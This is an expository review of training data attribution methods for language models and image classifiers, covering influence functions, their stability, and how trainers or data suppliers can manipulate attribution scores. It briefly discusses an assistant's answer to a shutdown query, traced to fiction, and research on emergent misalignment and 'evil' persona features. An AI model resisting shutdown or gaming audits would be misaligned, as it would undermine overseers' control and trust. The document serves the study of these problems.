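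A keyword filter is useful for finding copied text, because copied text shares words with its source. Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of a completion that copied a training passage, apart from famous quotations. When they used six famous passages as queries, the top results always contained the passage itself, so the method could probably have detected obvious copying.

The influence on a typical completion came from many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. That 1% still contains tens of thousands of passages, so someone who reads only the top ten sees very little of what contributed to the completion.

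### From shared words to shared themes

The lists changed with model size. For the shutdown query, the top passages for the smallest model included one about the Anglican church in colonial America and one about an Israeli coalition government. These two passages shared little with the query except words like "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which the crew prepares to leave the ship's computer behind. The next described a man dying of thirst in the desert.

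An arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips showed the same contrast. The smallest model's list had a legal document about clips on an elevator cable, while the largest model's had worked calculations. Influence across languages was also stronger in larger models. When the researchers translated two queries into Korean and Turkish, the most influential English passages had almost no effect on the translations in the smallest model, but the effect grew with model size.

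Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly. They also took the shutdown passages as a sign that the assistant was imitating characters in its training data rather than planning to survive. They called this weak evidence, because a model might learn to plan from so many passages that none would rank among the most influential.

The researchers did not retrain any model to test these interpretations, but they asked crowdworkers who knew nothing about the experiment to summarise the top passages for seven queries. The workers found most of the passages relevant. This makes it less likely that the researchers imagined the connections, but a relevant passage may not have had the estimated effect. *Under the Influence* cites the same study as evidence that influence follows surface features instead of meaning, but that claim fits the smallest model's lists much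 better than the largest model's.

### The effect of word order

The influential passages listed for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington" mentioned the office before the name. To test whether this order mattered, Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial passages about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of Astrobia, and computed the influence each would have. Rewording a passage made little difference as long as the name came last. Putting the name first sharply reduced the influence, and deleting the description of the office from those passages did not change it further, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

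They found a similar effect in translation. Passages with English text followed by Mandarin influenced an English-to-Mandarin query, but putting the Mandarin first usually cut their influence to a tenth or less.

An influence function describes only small changes around the final parameters, so the researchers warned that full training might still teach a model to reverse a fact. Later in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning language models on invented facts stated in one order. The models could not complete the facts in the reverse order, so the prediction was right, at least for fine-tuning.

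### Procedures and facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model solves maths problems by retrieving solutions or by applying a method. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems. They drew the documents at random from every stage of pretraining, which avoids the bias of a keyword filter but leaves out most of the corpus.

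Documents that influenced one maths problem tended to influence others of the same type, although the numbers differed. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Twenty of the problems asked for the slope of a line through two points. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of these problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

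The researchers found the answers to the maths problems among the 500 most influential documents for only two problems in the smaller model and none in the larger one. But other documents in the sample contained steps of the answer for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems. The researchers concluded that the models had learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them.

This reading is plausible, but the correlation could also come from the way the models write out their solutions. To check for superficial similarity, Ruis and colleagues used control questions such as "The slope of the line is −22. What is the slope of the line?" These mostly showed no correlation. But the answer to that question contains almost no worked steps, so it can't show whether the correlation comes from the procedure or from the format of the steps. The researchers noticed that formatting seemed to explain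 some of the correlation.

The models might still rely on rare documents that contain the solutions, which a random sample would mostly miss. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, since such calculations are common and the ones in the sample had little influence.

The top 500 documents included one with the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. Ruis and colleagues describe this as "relatively often", while *Under the Influence* says it happened in "only 30–55% of cases". Both descriptions are defensible, but the ranking did far better than chance. If ten of the 5 million documents state a fact, a random 500 would include one of them about 0.1% of the time.

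But the percentages don't measure how often the method fails. The sample may contain no document that answers an obscure question. The models had also answered half of the factual questions incorrectly, and there is no obvious reason why a document that states the right answer would make a wrong one more likely.

Ruis and colleagues retrained models only to test EK-FAC on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading comprehension questions, then repeated this without the 2,000 that EK-FAC ranked as most influential. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing random questions and 43% after removing those chosen by gradient similarity. This is good evidence that the EK-FAC ranking finds fine-tuning examples that matter to accuracy.

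It doesn't test whether the larger models learned procedures in pretraining. The closest test is in *MathaMAGICal*, where a much smaller model trained without worked examples solved no arithmetic problems. That result fits Ruis and colleagues' conclusion, but the procedure and the format were hard to separate there too.

### What to measure on a query

An influence score depends on which property of the output the researcher measures. Researchers usually measure the loss on the completion, which is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. A violent answer may mention laws, prices and privacy as well as violence, and training text about any of these topics can lower the loss.

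Even with the same completion, the list of most influential documents depends on which layers the researcher includes. When Grosse and colleagues used only the upper or only the lower third of the largest model's layers, the top passage for a query about the Consumer Price Index contained that phrase. When they used only the middle third, the top passage discussed other economic indicators and never mentioned the index.

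Dai and colleagues measured something narrower than the loss in their study of grammar. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and computed the margin $m$, the log-probability of the first minus that of the second. Their measure was

$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The gradient of this measure weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$. A pair on which the model has no preference ($m=0$) has weight 0.5, while one it gets right with a margin of 3 has weight 0.05. The ranking therefore favours sentences that could change the model's weakest preferences.

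For a trait such as flattery or malice, there may be no such pair, and no single answer represents the trait. Concept Influence, the variant that Kowal and colleagues proposed, therefore replaces the loss on one answer with a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that represents the trait. If $a(q)$ is the activity of one layer on the query, then $v\cdot a(q)$ measures how strongly the trait is present, and the estimated effect of removing a training example $z$ is

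$$\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(q)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Only the first factor differs from an ordinary influence function. A negative value means removing the example would weaken the trait on this query.

They illustrated the difference with a model that gave violent advice about revenge, in an answer that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. They grouped the influential training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which responds to a narrow range of text. The examples picked out by the ordinary scores fell under features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while those picked out by Concept Influence fell under features for slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

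This comparison uses one query and favours the method that starts with the concept. The researchers also report that Concept Influence's top feature scored almost 2,000 times higher than the ordinary method's. That ratio means little, because one score measures a change in loss and the other a change in internal activity.

### Tracing unwanted traits

The better evidence for Concept Influence comes from retraining. Kowal and colleagues made models less "evil" by removing the highest-ranked examples from the training data. They also fine-tuned models on only the top 10% to 20% of examples, and another language model sometimes rated these models more "evil" than ones trained on the full mixture of harmless and harmful data. On the insecure code dataset, models trained on the full mixture scored about 1 out of 100, while those trained on the selected examples scored about ten times as high.

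The advantage was less clear on ordinary data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on conversations written by volunteers, a few percent of which were toxic. This raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. The best result came from a method that uses no gradients and measures only how strongly each training example activates the trait's direction. Training on the 5% of examples that this method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67 and an "evil" score of 0.8.

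The simple method was also 20 times faster than Concept Influence. But it sometimes failed when the harmful examples did not resemble the trait, as with faulty maths solutions that made a model malicious in general. In such cases, a method that estimates the effect of training has an advantage over one that measures resemblance.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for possible origins of such traits in pretraining text. In four open models, fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened internal features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Artificially strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in the misaligned models brought their behavior almost back to normal. The researchers then ranked a million web documents by their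 connection to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

The steering experiments show that the features affect behaviour, but not that the stories created them, because a story about a villain would also activate a villain feature the model had learned from other text. A direct test would be to pretrain a model without such stories and see whether the same fine-tuning still makes it misbehave.

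### Choosing which documents count

A researcher reading a ranked list must decide how far down to read and which entries to treat as noise. Grosse and colleagues set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from one or two tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They say they don't know whether such passages are errors or real influences. Either way, setting them aside makes the remaining list look more sensible. Some of their examples also show the third- or fourth-ranked passage instead of the first because it was more interesting. Although they disclose these choices, the examples are still a selection.

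The choice of cutoff can reverse a conclusion. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) examines where the OLMo2 models learned to state how confident they are by comparing the influence of training text about a question's subject with that of text about confidence. For the 13-billion-parameter model, text about confidence seemed more influential when only the single most influential documents were compared, but text about the subject did when the scores of the top ten were averaged.

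Kowal and colleagues warn that people who look through top examples may miss patterns or see the ones they expect. The choice of attribution method can add to this bias. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports a claim about the data and leave out the others.

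Choosing a comparison in advance leaves less room for selection. *Small edits, large models* (2026) did this to study how advocates' edits to Wikipedia affect a model's values. The researchers ranked all 236 training documents with MAGIC, so they needed no filter. On 80 questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all advocacy edits in each of five training runs. If half of the documents were such edits, this would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand runs. On general questions about the same subjects, about half of the ten most influential documents were advocacy edits, as expected by chance. The edits therefore influenced answers about animal welfare in particular, though their order within the top ten varied between runs.

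Dai and colleagues listed the structural conditions that define each grammatical phenomenon, then counted how often the influential sentences met some of them, instead of judging the sentences by reading them. The median rate was 4.7 times that of random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than the random ones did, so keyword overlap can't explain the result. Phenomena of the same grammatical type also shared more of their influential sentences, although the ranking had no information about these types. Retraining without the influential sentences had already lowered accuracy, and the counts suggest that the models learned from the structure of those sentences.

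## Stability under small changes, other methods and manipulation

An explanation should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. If two photographs look identical and a network labels both "sunflower", mostly the same training images should have influenced both predictions. If the influential training images differ, either the influence estimates are unreliable or the network treats the two photographs differently.

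### Small changes to the query

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on a classifier of roses and sunflowers. Like Koh and Liang, they trained only the last layer of Inception v3. Their training set had 1,000 photographs. They then altered 200 test photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels in the direction that would most reduce the influence of the top three training images.

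The deliberate changes were too small to see and did not alter the predicted label. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. In one case the network became more confident that a photograph showed a sunflower, while the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. Random changes of a similar size had much less effect, lowering the rank correlation to about 0.8. Ordinary camera noise is therefore unlikely to reorder the list as much as a deliberate change can.

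A small edit to the query can reorder the training images because it changes the query's gradient. Up to a constant, the influence score of a training image $z$ is the dot product of that gradient with $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, which doesn't depend on the query. Suppose this vector is $(1,0)$ for one training image and $(0,4)$ for another, and the query's gradient is $(1,0.2)$. The scores are 1 and 0.8. If a small edit changes the query's gradient to $(1,0.3)$, the scores become 1 and 1.2, and the second image ranks first.

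High input dimension makes this easier because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a neuron computes $w^\top x$, where $w$ has length 1 and its weights are equal in size. If each of $d$ pixels moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by $\epsilon\sqrt d$, which is $100\epsilon$ for 10,000 pixels. If the pixels move up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by only $\epsilon$.

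Ghorbani and colleagues give a similar argument for a network with a single neuron. But in their calculation, every component of the query's gradient changes by the same proportion, which would rescale all the influence scores without changing their order. An edit has to change the gradient's direction to reorder the training images. In the flower classifier, it can do this by changing the features that the frozen layers pass to the last layer.

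They conclude that the network is fragile and that the interpretation methods correctly reflect its behaviour at two different inputs. This is convincing for gradient maps, which by definition measure the network's sensitivity. It is plausible for influence functions but untested, since the paper doesn't report retraining the last layer without the newly influential roses.

The feature maps were fragile too. Even after random changes of up to 8 levels, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000. Deliberate changes moved the focus of one map from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest to disturb.

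Rewording can have a similar effect on text. *DataDignity* (2026) tested a different method from influence functions, a scoring model trained to find the source document behind a language model's answer. For TinyLlama, the scorer ranked the right document in its top ten for 78% of ordinary queries but only 24% of queries reworded with synonyms. Retraining the scorer with other random seeds usually changed the result by less than 1.5 percentage points, so testing only different seeds would have made it look reliable.

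Small changes to the training data can also reorder influence rankings. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) tries to prove which pairs of examples keep their order under any small change. With ordinary distances it could not prove this for any pair, because attribution amplifies changes in directions where the data vary little, so it uses a distance that offsets the amplification. A pair without a proof may still be stable, since the proof considers the worst possible change.

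### Different random seeds

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) asked whether the leave-one-out effect itself is stable. They used training sets of 150 handwritten digits and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, which were small enough that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. For every training set, they trained from ten random starting points, or with ten random orders of the data, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run.

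They then tested whether each example's average effect differed from zero. The table gives the p-value for a two-layer network, averaged over all pairs of a training image and a test image. A p-value below 0.05 is usually taken as evidence that an effect is not just noise.

| Data and source of randomness | Actual effect | Influence function | Cosine similarity of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
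| Digits, order of the data | 0.025 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, starting parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, order of the data | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

In most rows, noise hides the typical effect, and this problem was worse in larger networks. When only the order of the digits varied, the average p-value for the actual effect rose from 0.025 in the two-layer network to 0.370 with a third layer and 0.786 in a vision transformer. But some pairs had a stable effect in nearly every experiment, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for those.

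The test may overstate the noise, though. If no example had any effect and the test measured the noise correctly, the p-values would average about 0.5, not 0.692. This is probably because the researchers trained models with and without an example from the same starting parameters, but the test compares every model of one kind with every model of the other. It therefore counts differences between starting points as noise, which a matched comparison would cancel. Still, matching wouldn't make the effects the same in every run. In *MathaMAGICal*, scores that followed each training run exactly were almost unrelated from one seed to another.

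The last column of the table shows that cosine similarity gave much steadier scores than the actual effects justified, and the researchers call these scores overconfident. A user who picked the method with the most stable scores would therefore have picked cosine similarity.

### Stable averages, unstable rankings

An average over many models can be stable even when no single model's ranking is. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models several times on each of many random subsets of the data, to separate the variation due to retraining from the variation due to the choice of subset. For the median query, the variance between retrainings on the same subset was 3.43 times the variance in the average output between subsets for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.39 times for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19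 times for BERT on a question-answering task.

If we train one model per subset, then do it all again with new seeds, the two sets of outputs have an expected correlation of about $1/(1+\lambda)$. With averages over $R$ models per subset, the correlation is about

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda/R}.$$

For the ResNet, this gives 0.23 for single models and 0.85 for averages of 20. Averaging over more models shrinks the random part of the output and makes the average stable. Any single model still has that random part, so even a perfect average would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the outputs of single models. The same reasoning applies to the scores of individual examples.

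Grouping examples can also make rankings more stable. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a model for tabular data on 5,000 artificial tasks and compared the rankings of those tasks between repeated runs. For influence functions, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for single tasks and 0.91 for tasks grouped by how they were generated. These figures are far higher than those in *MathaMAGICal*, perhaps because the query was average performance on 22 datasets, and averaging smooths out much of the noise.

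Their retraining experiments show that a stable ranking can still fail to identify the most important tasks. A ranking based on the similarity of the model's internal representations had a stability of 0.70, yet deleting its top 10% of tasks did less damage than deleting random ones. TracIn's ranking was nearly as stable as the influence functions' (0.80), but deleting its top tasks increased the damage over random deletion by only a quarter as much.

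### Noise in the method and variation in the model

A user can measure how much of the instability comes from the method by keeping one trained model and repeating only the influence calculation, with new random projections for TRAK or new batches for LiSSA. Any change in the ranking is then noise from the method, which more computation or averaging will reduce.

If the ranking is steady for each model but differs between models, the models may really depend on different examples. More computation on one model won't remove such differences, which is why Mlodozeniec and colleagues study a distribution of models. Scores computed for one model may not hold after retraining. An average over several models is useful for choosing future data, but it can't be used to explain why one of them made a particular mistake.

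Comparing influence scores across several trained models also gives a rough indication of which scores to distrust, and it takes much less computation than retraining without each example. On the digits, Nguyen and colleagues found that the scores varied most for the pairs whose actual effects varied most. But the comparison does not show whether the scores are accurate, because in the same experiment the average influence scores did not correlate with the average effects.

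### Models of different sizes

Researchers often compute attributions for a small model and apply them to a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* tested this by training language models of several sizes on ten collections of text. Across the ten, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model that took 175 times as much computation to train. This held even on some tests where the small model's answers were no better than guessing. The smallest model, with 40 million parameters, tracked the large one less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

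These correlations are for average test losses after changes to the whole training set, where much of the noise cancels out. On individual questions, the small and large models responded alike in the great majority of cases on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, but less consistently on SQuAD.

The researchers also computed TRAK scores for image networks of different widths and used them to predict the outputs of the largest. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. Using the small network therefore loses little accuracy, but accuracy was already low. With an LDS of 0.21, most of what determines the large network's output remains unpredicted, and the small and large networks could differ considerably in that part.

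This is compatible with Grosse and colleagues' finding that the influential passages change with model size, since two models can both improve when they train on more encyclopedia text even if different passages of it influence each model.

### Agreement between methods

A ranking from one method may not match the ranking from a different kind of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* compared twelve methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Agreement was low across families, and the rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible. These results varied little between language models.

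They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family, and across families only embeddings and shared words exceeded 65%. Gradient similarity predicted the pairwise rankings of a Hessian-based influence function well, even though their average rank correlation was negligible. The researchers take this to mean that methods can agree on pairs of documents while disagreeing on the full ranking.

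That explanation is doubtful, because the two measures are nearly the same for randomly chosen pairs. Rankings with a Kendall's $\tau$ of zero agree on exactly half of all pairs. The prediction test can score higher because it fits a separate weight for each query, and a negative weight reverses the ranking. High accuracy with a negligible average correlation therefore suggests that the two methods order the documents similarly for some queries and oppositely for others. This reversal matters a great deal to users because it makes helpful documents appear harmful.

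Methods from different families can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Keyword search often grouped documents that repeated the same instructions, whereas gradients and embeddings grouped answers with similar structure. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, influence functions and gradient similarity gave strongly related scores, but neither matched retraining, so agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate.

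Low agreement between methods lets a dishonest party pick the one that suits its claim. If four methods produced unrelated rankings, a given document would have about a 19% chance of reaching the top 5% in at least one of them. A court or an auditor should therefore have the parties name the method and the queries before anyone computes a score.

### Manipulated scores

Even if the method is named in advance, whoever trains the model can manipulate the influence rankings. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that a trainer can produce a model with similar accuracy but different rankings. They chose training images at random and tried to make each one the most influential. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images, depending on the dataset, while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. In another test, they manipulated the scores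 used by a procedure meant to make a model fairer, which widened the gap in outcomes between groups by up to 16 percentage points.

All these models were logistic regressions, for which influence functions are usually most trustworthy. The formula was correct for the model it was applied to, but honest training would have produced a different model. Yadav and colleagues also proved that some datasets contain examples that no logistic regression would place at the top of the influence ranking, but they don't show that such examples are common.

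An auditor who receives a model and its scores from the company under audit therefore has to trust the company's account of the training. The researchers suggest requiring either a cryptographic proof of honest training or a check that the model is at a minimum of its training loss. The check works well for logistic regression, where the minimum is usually unique and an auditor can find it independently. It is much weaker for neural networks, because honest training also often stops short of a minimum.

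Data suppliers can manipulate scores without controlling training. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied a scheme that pays suppliers whenever their examples rank among the 100 most influential for a test example. By slightly changing its own data, a dishonest supplier raised its share of the payments to between 1.9 and 6.4 times the original. It needed no access to the model's parameters or to other suppliers' data. The attacks worked against influence functions, TRAK and Shapley values, and on a small text generator as well as image classifiers. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research on attribution still rarely considers participants who behave this way.

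The inflated scores may be accurate, since unusual examples tend to have more influence and the altered data may have affected the model more. If so, the fault is in the payment rule, which treats influence as value. A buyer could retrain without the highest-paid suppliers' data and check whether the model gets worse, but an honest supplier whose data closely resemble someone else's might also fail that test.
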